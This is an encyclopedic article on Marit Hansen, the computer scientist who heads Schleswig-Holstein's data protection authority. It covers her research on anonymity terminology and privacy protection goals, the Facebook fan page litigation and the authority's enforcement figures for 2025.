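# Marit Hansen: computer scientist and data protection commissioner of Schleswig-Holstein

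## From computer science in Kiel to deputy commissioner, 1995 to 2015

Marit Hansen is a German computer scientist who joined the data protection authority of Schleswig-Holstein, Germany's northernmost state, in 1995. She became its deputy head in 2008 and commissioner in 2015. The authority is the Unabhängiges Landeszentrum für Datenschutz (ULD) in Kiel. Her technical work covers online anonymity and the design of systems that need little personal data. The title page of the ULD's *Tätigkeitsbericht 2026* (2026), its report on the year 2025, still lists her as commissioner. On 30 September 2026, ntv's *Ambrock soll Landes-Datenschutzbeauftragter werden* (2026) reported that a successor, Ambrock, was to take the post soon.

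Hansen was the first computer scientist and the first woman to head the ULD. Lawyers usually hold this kind of office, and in Karlstad University's *Marit Hansen, honorary doctor at the faculty of health, science and technology*, she speaks of "a field that has always been dominated by lawyers". Germany's first federal commissioner, Hans Peter Bull, was a constitutional lawyer. In June 2026 the federal parliament elected Moritz Hennemann, a law scholar from Freiburg, to the same post, as ntv's *Bundestag wählt den Juristen Hennemann zum neuen Datenschutzbeauftragten* (2026) reported.

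Her predecessor Helmut Bäumler, a lawyer who ran the authority from 1992 to 2004, thought the choice overdue. In his speech at her inauguration on 3 September 2015, *Rede des ehemaligen schleswig-holsteinischen Datenschutzbeauftragten (1992-2004) Dr. Helmut Bäumler anlässlich der Verabschiedung* (2015), he argued that many of the rules people live by now come from Silicon Valley as software. Because no parliament debates these rules and no official gazette prints them, he said, legal skill alone achieves little in data protection. That is fair, but the commissioner needs legal knowledge too, since the authority's orders and fines are legal acts that companies can challenge in court. Torsten Albig, then state premier, seems to have had this in mind when he described Hansen as a computer scientist well versed in law in *Rede von Ministerpräsident Torsten Albig zur Verabschiedung von Dr. Thilo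 Weichert* (2015).

### What the authority does, and what it protects

In Germany, a federal commissioner and the state authorities divide the work of data protection supervision. The ULD supervises public bodies and private companies in Schleswig-Holstein and also handles freedom of information, the public's right to see official records, as Hansen told a summer school in *Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2020). Anyone who thinks their data has been processed unlawfully can complain to the ULD under Article 77 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law that has applied since May 2018. The state parliament, the Schleswig-Holsteinischer Landtag, gives Hansen's office as the address for complaints in its own privacy notice.

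In 2025 the ULD received more than 2,200 reports of violations, about 40 percent more than the year before, and dealt with 775 notices of data breaches, according to MLex's *Schleswig-Holstein sees 40% increase in reports of data offenses* (2026). It imposed only five fines, totaling a little over 280,000 euros, so punishment seems to be a small part of its work.

The state parliament elects the commissioner and receives an annual report from her. The office used to be more closely tied to parliament. When Hansen started, it was called "The State Commissioner for Data Protection with the President of the Schleswig-Holstein Parliament", a name she later described as too long and a possible deterrent to applicants.

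Personal data are any information about an identified or identifiable living person. Even a customer number or an internet address can be enough to make someone identifiable if it can be traced back to them. The GDPR puts the main duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. In her slides for the summer school, Hansen uses the stock characters of cryptography to explain how data protection differs from ordinary computer security. Alice sends Bob a message and Eve tries to listen in. A security engineer treats Eve as the adversary, but in data protection the adversary is Bob, "or at least he is one of them". Bob stands for the bank, employer or public office that receives the data properly and can then do more with them than Alice would like. The law exists because such organisations are usually much more powerful than the people whose data they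 receive.

Privacy-enhancing technologies are technical methods that reduce the personal data a system needs or reveals, so that Alice has less to fear from Bob. The American cryptographer David Chaum published the important early ideas, starting in the late 1970s. The best known is the mix, from 1981, which addresses a weakness of proxies. A user can hide from a website by sending requests through a proxy, a go-between whose address is the only one the website sees, but the proxy's operator still sees everything.

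Chaum replaced the single go-between with a chain of mixes. The sender wraps a message in layers of encryption, one for each mix. Every mix collects messages from many senders, removes one layer and passes the batch on in a different order, so an onlooker cannot match incoming messages to outgoing ones. Only the first mix receives the sender's identity and only the last receives the destination, and one honestly run mix is enough to keep the two from being linked. Chaum also assumed an opponent who could watch the whole network, because a system safe from such an observer is safe from every weaker one. In Bachmann and Bialski's interview *The terms of anonymity* (2017), Hansen said that nobody at the time imagined this observer existed, but "now in the meantime we have found out" that it does.

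### A computer scientist among lawyers

Hansen studied computer science at Kiel University, with a minor in medicine. In the early 1990s the university asked Bäumler to lecture to the computer scientists on data protection law. In her inaugural speech, *Verabschiedung von Dr. Thilo Weichert und Amtsantritt von Marit Hansen* (2015), Hansen credited the invitation partly to the computer science student council and associated students like herself, who were organising alternative events during the university strikes of those years.

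Bäumler remembered a well-filled hall, with Hansen among the student activists in the front row, asking many questions. The course at that time led to no examination or certificate, so students came out of interest. Once it counted towards a degree, he noted, it attracted a different type of student. When Hansen later applied for a job at his office, she had excellent references, but so did other applicants, and her curiosity partly decided the matter. She began in May 1995, having only just received her diploma. The ULD's *Marit Hansen* (2017), a short official biography, confirms the year and says that she held various posts there before becoming commissioner. One of them, by Bäumler's account, was chair of the staff council.

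The office had nine people when Bäumler took over in 1992 and more than forty by the time he left. Hansen recalled feeling "a little lonely" at first as a computer scientist, because the discussion was mainly legal, though Bäumler always made her feel that her ideas were welcome.

Part of the trouble was language. German data protection acts defined "anonymised" differently, and Schleswig-Holstein's definition differed from the federal one. Legislation was also starting to include pseudonyms, often with incompatible definitions. Lawyers and computer scientists could misunderstand each other over a word like "attacker" without noticing. Hansen explained in *The terms of anonymity* that a lawyer takes the word to mean someone who intends harm, whereas a computer scientist means only a party with certain powers, defined by how fast its computers are and whether it can insert its own messages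 or only watch. A police force with a court order is an attacker in the computer scientist's sense.

She had arrived at a good moment, however. In 1995 the Dutch data protection official John Borking and colleagues published the report *Privacy-enhancing technologies: The path to anonymity*, which gave the field its name and brought the ideas of Chaum and others to data protection officials, many of whom had until then treated technology as a threat. Bäumler quickly adopted the new view and in 1996 devoted his authority's summer academy, its annual public conference, to "data protection through technology".

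### From holidays in Dresden to an innovation centre

Andreas Pfitzmann drew Hansen into research. He was a computer scientist who had been among the first to develop Chaum's ideas further, and he became professor at the Technical University of Dresden. She met him while still a student, at events in Kiel, some of which Bäumler had organised to bring the scientific side into the debate. In a talk in his memory, *Travelling the Path of Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2020), she put the Kieler Netztage of 1993 first among their milestones. Critical net activists from her own circle had set up this conference on computer networks, and the topic she recalled from it was "legal certainty despite anonymity in open digital systems". Law and anonymity are usually seen as opposed, and much of the pair's later work dealt with combining them.

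The authority had no budget for such work, so Hansen at first used her holidays to go to Dresden and write research contributions with Pfitzmann's team. Grants from a federal ministry and the European Commission later made the arrangement official and paid for her own team of computer scientists, lawyers, sociologists and economists in Kiel. This work led to the ULD-i, the authority's innovation centre for privacy and security. Internet Policy Review's *Marit Hansen* credits her with founding both the centre and a division for privacy technology projects.

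Hansen told the parliament that had just elected her that the ULD-i had won projects worth more than 10 million euros since 1999. That is roughly 600,000 euros a year over some sixteen years, a large sum for an office of about forty people. Bäumler said that outside money, which the office itself sought in Brussels, paid for around a third of the staff in his day. He was proud of this, but in the same speech he called the authority understaffed. An office with such grants could still be short of staff, because they fund research posts only while a project runs and do not fund people to handle complaints.

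Hansen said regulators should do research to make scientific results usable for authorities, though she did not want them to drop all their other work for it. She argued that researchers and regulators had too little contact and often used different language, and that politicians cannot choose technical options they do not know about.

The ULD also mixed disciplines outside Hansen's own team. According to Stiftung Datenschutz's *Curriculum Vitae Kirsten Bock* (2026), Bock, a lawyer and legal philosopher, worked at the ULD from 2004 to 2023 and founded the European privacy seal EuroPriSe there, which later became part of a separate company. Meiko Jensen joined with a doctorate in cloud security and stayed as a senior researcher until 2016, according to the speaker profile *Dr Meiko Jensen*.

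An early joint project with Dresden was AN.ON, which ran from 2001 to 2006 and built a working anonymity service out of Chaum's mixes. In the better-known Tor network, a message can take any route through the available relays. AN.ON used fixed cascades, in which the order of the mixes was set, users knew who ran each one, and the operators had signed contracts. This difference shows the lawyers' influence. Hansen had heard the two designs debated in 2000 at a workshop in Berkeley, California, which she attended with members of Pfitzmann's group. The Americans objected that somebody has to coordinate a cascade, and that this helps an attacker. The Germans replied that users who know the operators can check their reputation and ask which country's law applies to them. Hansen conceded that an intelligence agency could in theory gain control of a cascade too. Years later she also noted a legal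 difficulty, that when a design depends on no single party knowing everything, it is hard to say who the controller is and who answers for mistakes.

Most of the European projects dealt with identity management, which means deciding what to reveal about oneself to whom. Someone who hires a car, for example, usually shows their whole driver's licence, and if an insurer sees the same licence number, the two firms can link their records. An attribute-based credential, a digital certificate issued by a trusted body, avoids this by letting the holder prove a single fact, such as having a valid licence, without giving their name. Nobody can tell that two such proofs came from the same certificate.

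Karlstad University's *Marit Hansen (ICPP, Schleswig-Holstein, Germany)* describes her role in the two largest projects of the 2000s. PRIME (Privacy and Identity Management for Europe, 2004 to 2008) developed tools for privacy-friendly identity management. Hansen was responsible for its "Outreach" activity, led the block "Tutorials and Dissemination" and took part in several other work packages. In FIDIS (Future of Identity in the Information Society, 2004 to 2009), a research network, she ran the activity "High-Tech IDs". She also worked on a comparative study of identity management systems for the European Commission's research centre in Seville in 2003, and on PRISE, a project on security research and privacy, from 2006 to 2008.

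Hansen also took part in PRIME's successor, PrimeLife. She wrote or co-wrote six chapters of the project's final book of 2011, according to the ULD's publication list *Marit Hansen* (2015). They include one on privacy across a whole lifetime, one on icons for privacy policies, and the closing chapter, "PrimeLife's Legacy", with the cryptographer Jan Camenisch. She also contributed to the book of a later project, ABC4Trust, which tested attribute-based credentials in a school in Söderhamn, Sweden.

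Judging by these roles, Hansen's job was mostly to explain the cryptography, collect the requirements and tie the technology to the law, and seldom to invent the cryptography herself. Though Hansen was a computer scientist, Bäumler praised her for bringing the legal side into the European projects. The technology may have reached few ordinary users. In 2015 Bäumler was still hoping that data protection through technology would turn up in the products of the computer shop round the corner, and five years later Hansen told her summer school audience that "success stories are rare". The obstacles she listed for attribute-based credentials included the need for an infrastructure to issue and revoke them and the fact that they are "different from today".

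### Deputy to Thilo Weichert

Thilo Weichert succeeded Bäumler in 2004 and led the ULD for eleven years. *Abschied und Neuanfang* (Caspar, 2015) dates his first term from 2004 to 2009. Weichert let Hansen go on expanding the research side, and in 2008 she became his deputy, a post she held for seven years.

Hansen had also met Weichert at the 1993 Kieler Netztage, a conference run by network enthusiasts. He contributed a paper "against the zeitgeist of computer and networking fetishism". At his farewell, Hansen told the guests that it was the only paper in the printed proceedings that looked as if it had been written on a typewriter, and that many of its points still held.

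As commissioner, Weichert favoured public confrontation. Albig called him Germany's best-known data protectionist and said people had sometimes wrongly dismissed his lonely fight against Facebook as cranky. Weichert answered journalists quickly and in vivid language. Bäumler admired his honesty but conceded that he was perhaps not always a born diplomat, and expected Hansen to hold an intelligent dialogue with business and politics. Her programme differed in emphasis from Weichert's. She said that data protection had to be manageable for small firms and voluntary groups too, and that it was up to the authority to make proposals that worked in practice.

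The contrast is easy to exaggerate, since all this comes from one ceremony, where nobody had much reason to be unkind. Hansen said on the same day that anyone who shies away from conflict is wrong for the job. She also objected to the picture of an office that did nothing but fight Facebook. Her list of the office's summer academies supports her, since only one of the twelve themes from 2004 to 2015 was social networks, and others included online government services, the surveillance of employees and big data. The two also worked closely together on quieter projects, such as a German translation of "The Right to Privacy", the American essay by Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, which they published in 2012.

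The period just before the parliament chose Hansen to succeed Weichert in 2015 was awkward, because she was both his loyal deputy and a competitor for his job. She thought they had managed it extremely well.

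## Defining anonymity and setting goals for privacy engineering

The argument over mixes in Berkeley in 2000 showed that the two sides had no common terms for comparing their designs. Pfitzmann, who had been lecturing on anonymity, had begun to define the terms for his own use. At the workshop he wrote them on transparencies, which he layered to show which level the group was discussing. Hansen recalled in *The terms of anonymity* that the participants argued about the terms on a flat roof, and that Pfitzmann changed almost everything as a result.

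*A terminology for talking about privacy by data minimization* (2010), a set of definitions Hansen wrote with Pfitzmann, became her best-known technical work. Pfitzmann alone signed the first version, dated 28 July 2000. Hansen, who then published as Marit Köhntopp, signed the second four weeks later, and both signed most of the later ones. They published the versions online and invited public comment. By 2010 the change history named about forty other people, including volunteers who had translated the main terms into languages including Czech and Greek.

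Hansen said she and Pfitzmann argued about each word until they were satisfied, so it makes little sense to credit individual definitions to either of them. But the original scheme was Pfitzmann's, and the part on identity management, which they added in 2004, was closest to Hansen's own projects at the time.

### Anonymity from the attacker's side

Pfitzmann and Hansen start with a setting in which senders send messages to recipients over a network while an attacker watches. The attacker uses everything it can observe and forgets nothing, but it cannot learn from a message's contents who sent or received it. It wants to know about some "item of interest", such as who sent a particular message.

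Anonymity means that an attacker cannot sufficiently identify someone within a set of people, the anonymity set. The set contains everyone who, as far as this attacker knows, might have sent a message. Pfitzmann and Hansen call these people "the usual suspects" in a footnote. Because the set depends on the attacker's knowledge, the same person can be anonymous to a neighbour but not to the telephone company.

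Pfitzmann and Hansen suggest using Claude Shannon's entropy to measure an attacker's uncertainty about who sent a message. For *n* equally likely senders, the entropy is log₂ *n* bits. If the attacker considers 100 people equally likely to have sent the message, the entropy is log₂ 100, or about 6.64 bits. If the attacker then learns that 90 of them were offline at the time, ten equally likely senders remain and the entropy falls to log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits.

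The change of −3.32 bits is the anonymity delta, the sender's anonymity after the attacker's observations minus the anonymity before them. It can never be positive, because an attacker who forgets nothing cannot put anyone back on the list of suspects. The delta helps to show what a system has revealed. If the attacker had known all along that the 90 were offline, the delta would be zero because the network would have leaked nothing, although the sender would still have only nine others to hide among.

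The word "sufficiently" in the definition sets no threshold, so it doesn't settle whether the sender is still anonymous among ten people. Pfitzmann and Hansen conceded that some applications might need a threshold but did not propose one. Ten possible senders may be enough to protect someone who complains about the canteen, but too few to protect a whistleblower whose employer can question all ten. Since no single number would suit both cases, leaving the threshold open was probably right for a paper that defines terms, but it is awkward for an authority like the ULD, which has to decide whether a given dataset counts as anonymous.

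Entropy can also be misleading. If one person is the sender with probability 1/2 and a million others share the other half equally, the entropy is about 11 bits, well above the 6.64 bits in the first example, but the extra million people don't make the main suspect any more anonymous. For this reason Pfitzmann and Hansen distinguish the anonymity of a system's users as a whole from the anonymity of each individual, and say that both need to be measured.

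### Which property implies which

Two items are unlinkable if an attacker cannot tell with sufficient certainty whether they belong together. With 100 equally likely senders, two messages are unlinkable when the probability that one person sent both is close to 1/100. If the attacker cannot link a person to a message, that person is anonymous with respect to it. The attacker may still be able to tell that several encrypted messages belong to one transaction, for instance from their timing, without knowing whose transaction it is.

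Undetectability means that the attacker cannot sufficiently tell whether an item exists, such as a message that looks like random noise. This can hold only against outsiders, since the recipient knows about the message. Unobservability is stronger because it requires both that outsiders cannot detect the message and that the sender and recipient are anonymous even to each other.

For the same attacker, the following holds:

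- Unobservability implies undetectability, and it also implies anonymity.
- Sender anonymity implies relationship anonymity, which means that the attacker cannot tell who is communicating with whom. Recipient anonymity implies it as well.

Relationship anonymity is possible without sender or recipient anonymity. Someone who watches all the lines into and out of Chaum's mixes sees who sends and who receives, but cannot match senders to recipients. Users can get closer to unobservability by adding dummy traffic, meaningless messages that keep the lines busy whether or not anyone has a real message to send.

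In 2007 Sandra Steinbrecher, one of the paper's regular commenters, found a counterexample to the second rule. If many people each send an anonymous message to the same recipient, every sender knows where their own message went, so the relationship is not secret. Pfitzmann and Hansen replied that they had only outsiders in mind, and narrowed the definition. The narrower definition may still fail, because an outsider who sees five people send one message each, and one person receive all five, knows that all five wrote to that person, even without knowing who wrote which message.

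A more formal treatment makes such gaps easier to find. Alejandro Hevia and Daniele Micciancio had published one in 2008 that proved how their variants of anonymity relate to one another. Pfitzmann and Hansen admitted that their own approach was less formal, but pointed out that Hevia and Micciancio's had no counterpart to relationship anonymity.

Pseudonymity is a different sort of term because it describes a tool, not the level of protection that results. A pseudonym is any identifier other than a real name, such as a mobile phone number that someone gives to everybody for years. The protection depends on how widely people reuse the pseudonym. Using a separate one for each shop makes it harder for two shops to link their records, and using a new one for each transaction comes close to full anonymity. Pseudonyms also allow accountability. The holder can deposit money to cover claims, or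 a trusted broker can check the holder's identity and disclose it only under agreed conditions. This is one answer to the old question from the Kieler Netztage of how to have legal certainty despite anonymity.

### From the paper to an internet document

The paper's influence is clearest at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the internet's protocols. Pfitzmann, Hansen and Tschofenig (2010) recast the paper as a draft for protocol designers, *Terminology for Talking about Privacy by Data Minimization*. Pfitzmann died later that year. Hansen, Tschofenig and Smith (2012) produced a much shorter version, *Privacy Terminology*, in which they acknowledged that parts came from the original and thanked Pfitzmann for his work on it.

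That draft gave way to RFC 6973, *Privacy Considerations for Internet Protocols* (Cooper, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2013), on which Hansen is sixth of seven authors. Its definitions of the anonymity set, unlinkability and undetectability are close to those of 2010, though its reference list omits the terminology paper. In RFC 6973, "attacker", the word that had confused lawyers, means only a party acting without authorisation. A party with at least tacit permission, such as the recipient or a relay, is an "observer". This suits data protection better than the older usage, in which "attacker" could mean either the intended recipient or an intruder.

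RFC 6973 is non-binding advice. It includes a questionnaire for protocol designers, with questions such as how long identifiers last and who can see them. In discussing software that shows whether a contact is online, Cooper and colleagues admitted that they had not yet had much success in getting privacy mechanisms implemented.

Elsewhere the terms spread partly through people who had helped write them. According to FIDIS's *Terminology*, most contributors to that project's own collection of terms had also contributed to the paper. A computer science course at Carleton University in Canada also uses excerpts from Pfitzmann and Hansen, with an added remark that user control over linking seems to be the opposite of what happens on most websites.

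The last version dates from August 2010. Hansen at first did not feel like continuing alone, and she later realised that as head of the ULD she could not easily do so, because changing a definition might become political. She also acknowledged a gap in the paper, which deals with communication, where encryption can hide the contents. A database is of little use unless someone can read it, and whoever reads it may be able to link its entries with other data. The need for a common vocabulary has also persisted, and the ULD later served as intermediary between technical and legal partners in a research project that drew up another one, AnoMed's *Terminologies on Pseudonymization and Anonymization*.

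### Three more goals for data protection

Computer security has long had three protection goals. Confidentiality keeps unauthorised parties away from data, integrity prevents unauthorised or unnoticed changes, and availability ensures that data and services are there when needed. None of these goals stops an authorised recipient from misusing the data.

Pfitzmann worked with Hannes Federrath on the ordering of security goals in *Gliederung und Systematisierung von Schutzzielen in IT-Systemen* (2000). In 2009 he and Martin Rost, a colleague of Hansen's at the ULD, proposed three additional goals for data protection, which Rost lists in *Die Neuen Schutzziele* (2010) as transparency, intervenability and unlinkability. Also in 2010, Germany's data protection authorities called for the law to set concrete protection goals in *Ein modernes Datenschutzrecht für das 21. Jahrhundert*.

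The scheme competed with Privacy by Design, a set of seven principles for building privacy into systems from the start. Rost and Bock (2011), in *Privacy by Design and the New Protection Goals*, argued for merging the two. They thought the advantage of the protection goals was that they fit the risk analysis methods security staff already use.

Hansen defined the three goals more exactly, connected them with known techniques and tried them out, but she did not originate them. With Harald Zwingelberg, she applied them to electronic identity cards in *Privacy Protection Goals and Their Implications for eID Systems* (2012). *Protection Goals for Privacy Engineering* (2015), which she wrote with Rost and Jensen, the cloud security researcher who had joined the ULD, contains the fullest statement of the goals.

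Hansen and colleagues define unlinkability there as the property that nobody can link data across domains, where a domain is defined by a common purpose and context. In the terminology paper, unlinkability depended on what an attacker could work out. Under the new definition, a bank may connect a customer's payments to run the account, but it may not connect them with the customer's health records. This brings the term close to the legal rule that organisations may use data only for the purpose they collected it for.

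Transparency means that people can understand and reconstruct the processing at any time, including its legal and organisational side. Intervenability means that someone can step in, whether the processing is running or still being planned. In a talk of the same year, *The Art of Intervenability for Privacy Engineering*, Hansen broke this down into who can intervene, where, when and how. She, Jensen and Rost list techniques for intervening, including a stop button, a help desk and a manual override for automated decisions. They also list external supervisory authorities, which would include the ULD.

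Hansen and colleagues arrange the six goals as a star with three axes, because each goal pulls against another:

| Pair | At one extreme | At the other |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality and availability | Nobody has access | Everybody has access |
| Integrity and intervenability | Nothing can change, and the processor sets the rules | Everything can change, and the individual sets the rules |
| Unlinkability and transparency | No linkable data, no disclosure of the process | Fully linkable data, full disclosure of the process |

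No useful system sits at the end of any axis, so the designer has to choose a point on each.

### The goals applied to an electricity meter

Smart electricity meters illustrate these choices. In her 2020 slides, *Cybersicherheit und Datenschutz*, Hansen warned that detailed readings let others spy on a household. Even when readings are limited to one every quarter of an hour, the 96 readings a day still show when people sleep, cook and go out, and whether they have guests or a new baby. She listed several safeguards without sorting them by goal, but they fit the scheme fairly well.

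Confidentiality requires that outsiders cannot read the meter remotely, and the Federal Office for Information Security sets technical requirements to ensure this. Integrity requires that nobody can falsify the readings on their way to the supplier. Availability matters because the supplier needs the readings to bill and the household needs them to check the bill.

Germany's act on the digitisation of the energy transition mainly supports unlinkability. It regulates who receives which data for which purpose, and Hansen also mentions pseudonyms and deletion deadlines. A grid operator, for example, needs to know the load on a street but not which family is cooking. Logs of the data transmissions provide transparency. Intervenability gets the least attention in her list. Deletion deadlines help, but a household also needs a way to dispute a wrong reading or stop a transmission that should not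 happen.

The six goals conflict here. A log of every transmission lets the household see who has received its data, but it is also another record about the household. The supplier wants readings that nobody can alter, while a customer with a faulty meter wants them corrected. A reasonable solution is to keep the original reading and attach a signed correction. The quarter-hour limit is harder to settle, because longer intervals would reveal less about the household but also less about the grid, and the six goals do not determine how long the interval should be.

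Pohle (2019), in *Privacy and Data Protection by Design*, makes a broader version of this objection. He compares privacy by design without a definition of privacy to "democracy by design" that doesn't specify whether the democracy is direct or representative. He is criticising the whole debate, but the meter example shows how his objection applies to the goals. Suppose a customer agrees to a reading every minute in return for a cheaper tariff. Anyone who sees privacy as individual control will accept the deal, while anyone who thinks data protection exists to limit powerful organisations may still object, and both could interpret the six goals to fit their view. The goals are better understood as a checklist that helps engineers and lawyers avoid overlooking something, and the objection matters little for that use.

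Others found the checklist useful. In *The Privacy Case*, Ionescu and Engelbrecht (2016) applied privacy protection goals to smart grids, and the privacy engineering project PRIPARE (2015) included the ULD's goals in its proposals for an international framework.

### ENISA and the Standard Data Protection Model

Hansen was also one of seven authors of *Privacy and Data Protection by Design*, a 2014 report from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, meant to help turn a legal principle into engineering practice. Her share is difficult to isolate, because the seven signed it as a group and its eight design strategies came from the Dutch computer scientist Jaap-Henk Hoepman. Porcedda (2018), in *'Privacy by Design' in EU Law*, cites the report as an example of computer scientists developing technical goals that carry legal requirements into software and hardware. She adds that legal scholars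 see limits to the approach in the law itself. The GDPR, for instance, places the duty of data protection by design on controllers and not on manufacturers, which Hansen has criticised as commissioner. Hansen and Jensen both contributed to a later ENISA report, *Data Protection Engineering*.

In Germany the goals became part of an official method. In autumn 2015 the Datenschutzkonferenz (DSK), the joint conference of the federal and state data protection authorities, recommended version 0.9 of the Standard Data Protection Model (*Standard-Datenschutzmodell*, 2015). Rost led the subgroup that edited it, so he contributed more to the model than Hansen, who had only that summer become head of the authority where he worked.

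A controller uses the model to turn a legal duty into concrete measures. It first divides one processing operation, such as electricity billing, into its components. It then determines the level of protection from how deeply the processing interferes with people's rights, and selects measures for each goal to match that level. *SDM Methodology*, the English text of version 1.0, has separate chapters on the components and the protection levels.

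Starting from people's rights avoids a problem that Hansen described in an October 2015 talk in Stockholm, *Protection Goals for Privacy Auditing and Privacy Engineering*. Ordinary risk management allows a company to avoid, reduce, share or accept a risk. She warned that this can be problematic when the risk is the violation of a basic right. For example, a power company can insure itself against the cost of a data leak, but the insurance doesn't help a family whose habits the leak revealed.

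The model's supporters kept debating how to make the goals more precise. Rost (2018) introduced several attempts in an issue of the journal *Datenschutz und Datensicherheit*. Pohle suggested that different goals should take priority in different phases of processing, which would resolve some of the conflicts between them. Eva Schlehahn argued that the model also fits the EU's separate data protection rules for police and justice. Jensen examined whether anyone could measure how well a system meets the goals, and concluded that effective data protection depends above all on authorisation.

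## Commissioner since 2015: election, enforcement and the planned handover

Hansen's predecessor, Weichert, had hoped for a third term, as had many people in Kiel, but the state parliament decided against it. At the handover ceremony in the parliament's chamber on 3 September 2015, Albig openly acknowledged this, said the decision had been made by the slimmest of margins, and called the event a gesture of reconciliation. Two five-year terms beginning in 2004 would have ended in 2014, so Weichert seems to have run the office for most of another year before the parliament chose Hansen, his deputy and competitor.

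Hansen had already started work by the day of the ceremony, since she told the guests that in her first days in office she had been advised not to try to please everybody. With both of her living predecessors in the room, she also said that she and the ULD would have to act independently of its former heads. A ULD leaflet later gave 2016 as the year of her election, but Albig had already congratulated her on it on the day of the ceremony.

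She said then that the coming EU data protection reform would dominate the next five years. The ULD says her time in office ends in September 2026. That is eleven years after the ceremony, which would fit a five-year term followed by a six-year one.

### The Facebook fan page

Hansen inherited a lawsuit that was almost four years old. On 3 November 2011 the ULD had ordered the Wirtschaftsakademie Schleswig-Holstein, a private training company, to take down its Facebook fan page or pay a penalty. Businesses and clubs use fan pages to present themselves to Facebook users and other visitors. Facebook placed cookies on visitors' computers, small files with an identifying code that stayed active for two years. It used the data to compile visitor statistics, which it gave to the page's operator free of charge. The operator could not switch this function off. The ULD complained that neither the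 academy nor Facebook told visitors that Facebook was collecting and using their data.

The academy answered that it was the wrong target. Facebook set the cookies and held the data, and the academy saw only anonymous totals. This was a reasonable point, but the ULD in Kiel had difficulty taking action against Facebook, whose European business was based in Ireland. When the ULD later ordered Facebook directly to let people use pseudonyms, the administrative court in Schleswig suspended the order in 2013 because it found that Irish law applied.

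The academy won in the administrative court, which annulled the ULD's order in October 2013, and in the state's higher administrative court, which rejected the ULD's appeal in September 2014. Both courts held that a fan page operator is not a controller. The Federal Administrative Court was inclined to agree. In February 2016, in Hansen's first year in office, it asked the EU Court of Justice whether an authority could still act against a company that was not a controller but had chosen an unsuitable platform, by analogy with companies' duty to choose their contractors carefully.

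The Court of Justice reasoned more directly in its judgment of 5 June 2018, *Wirtschaftsakademie Schleswig-Holstein* (C-210/16). It applied the data protection directive of 1995, the GDPR's predecessor, which defined a controller as whoever determines the purposes and means of processing, "alone or jointly with others". The judges agreed that Facebook was the main controller and that merely using Facebook does not make anyone a controller. But by opening a page, the academy had given Facebook the opportunity to place cookies on the computers of everyone who visited, including people with no Facebook account. The academy could also set criteria for the statistics, such as the age, sex, occupation or location of the audience it wanted to reach, and so it influenced what Facebook processed and for what purpose.

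That made the academy jointly responsible. It received only anonymous figures, but the directive did not require every joint controller to have access to the personal data. Using someone else's platform on that platform's terms did not excuse the academy either. The judges added that joint responsibility need not be equal, and that an authority has to assess each party's share from the circumstances.

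The Court held the academy responsible as well as Facebook, but the argument about influence is the weakest part of its reasoning. The academy could choose filters for its statistics but could not refuse the cookies, so its only power over the "means" was to accept Facebook as it was or stay away. The opposite ruling would still have been worse, because any organisation could then have sent its visitors to a platform and profited from the resulting statistics without any responsibility.

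After the case returned to the German courts, the Federal Administrative Court ruled on 11 September 2019 that the ULD had been entitled to pick the academy instead of Facebook, because it could expect a quick result from an order against a local operator but not from one against Facebook. The court also accepted that a shutdown could be proportionate if the operator had no other way to stop the violation. It sent the question of whether Facebook's processing had been unlawful in 2011 back to the higher administrative court in Schleswig, which found on 25 November 2021 that the processing had been unlawful and upheld the order.

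The ULD won ten years after issuing the order, by which time the version of Facebook at issue no longer existed. Courts and authorities across the EU now rely on the 2018 judgment when several organisations take part in the same data processing, but its effect on fan pages themselves has been modest. In 2023 the federal commissioner ordered the German government's press office to close its Facebook page, and in July 2025 the administrative court in Cologne annulled that order. The court held that Meta, Facebook's owner, alone had to obtain consent for the cookies, and that running a page did not by itself make the press office a joint controller. This is hard to reconcile with the reasoning of 2018, though the press office also had less influence on the statistics than the academy had.

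### New powers under the GDPR

The GDPR began to apply eleven days before the Court of Justice ruled. Under the old federal act, a German authority could normally fine a company up to 300,000 euros. The GDPR raised the limit to 20 million euros or 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It also gave every authority in the EU the same powers. Hansen can demand information, enter premises, warn an organisation about processing it is planning, reprimand it for a violation, order changes, and limit or ban the processing. Her predecessors could do little more than lodge a formal objection against public bodies. She can now give them binding orders too, although German law exempts most of them from fines.

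The GDPR weakened her position in one respect. When a company is active in several EU countries, the authority in the country of its main base takes the lead. For Meta, that is the Irish authority. The Court of Justice had also ruled in the fan page case that, under the old directive, the ULD could act against Facebook's German subsidiary without waiting for the Irish authority. Under the GDPR, the ULD mostly has to put its case to the Irish authority, so it is still easier to act against local operators.

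Between 2016 and 2018, the ULD told organisations that the GDPR differed little from the earlier German acts and that they would only need to change or add a few things. Looking back after ten years, it conceded that this advice, though true of the law, had been "too optimistic" about the organisations, many of which had never complied with the earlier acts. These organisations noticed data protection only when media stories about huge fines appeared, and the ULD suspects that people selling compliance services helped spread those stories. Hansen thinks data protection has had a reputation as a bogeyman ever since.

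Other parts of the GDPR have hardly been used. The European Commission has had the power since 2016 to introduce standard icons that would make privacy notices easier to understand, a subject Hansen had worked on in PrimeLife, but it has not done so. The ULD suggests giving the task to the European Data Protection Board, the joint body of the EU's data protection authorities, if the Commission doesn't want it.

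### Complaints, breaches and fines in 2025

Complaints to the ULD held fairly steady for some years after the GDPR's introduction and then rose steeply:

| Year | Written complaints |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 1,464 |
| 2022 | 1,334 |
| 2023 | 1,344 |
| 2024 | 1,628 |
| 2025 | 2,276 |

The ULD attributes the increase to greater awareness, and partly to AI systems that advise people on complaining and write the complaint for them. Of the 2,276 complaints, it passed 437 on to other authorities because they fell outside its jurisdiction. It handled the remaining 1,839, of which 1,498 concerned companies and other private bodies.

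Reports of data breaches rose from 602 to 775. Controllers must report a breach to the authority unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk, so the increase may reflect more breaches or a greater willingness to report them. The ULD assumes that many cases still go unreported, out of ignorance or in the hope that nobody will find out. Most of the cases in its annual report are small. For example, someone offered a used hard disk for sale with data still on it, a photo booth kept its visitors' pictures, and a medical practice handed blank prescriptions to a pill dealer.

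In response, the ULD issued 35 warnings, nine reprimands and five fines, but did not order anyone to change or restrict their data processing. Even if all these measures had resulted from complaints, fewer than 3% of complaints would have led to one. The fines totalled slightly more than 280,000 euros, less than the old limit for a single case. One concerned a company that had analysed customer data for advertising, and another a doctor who had published patient data in reply to an online review.

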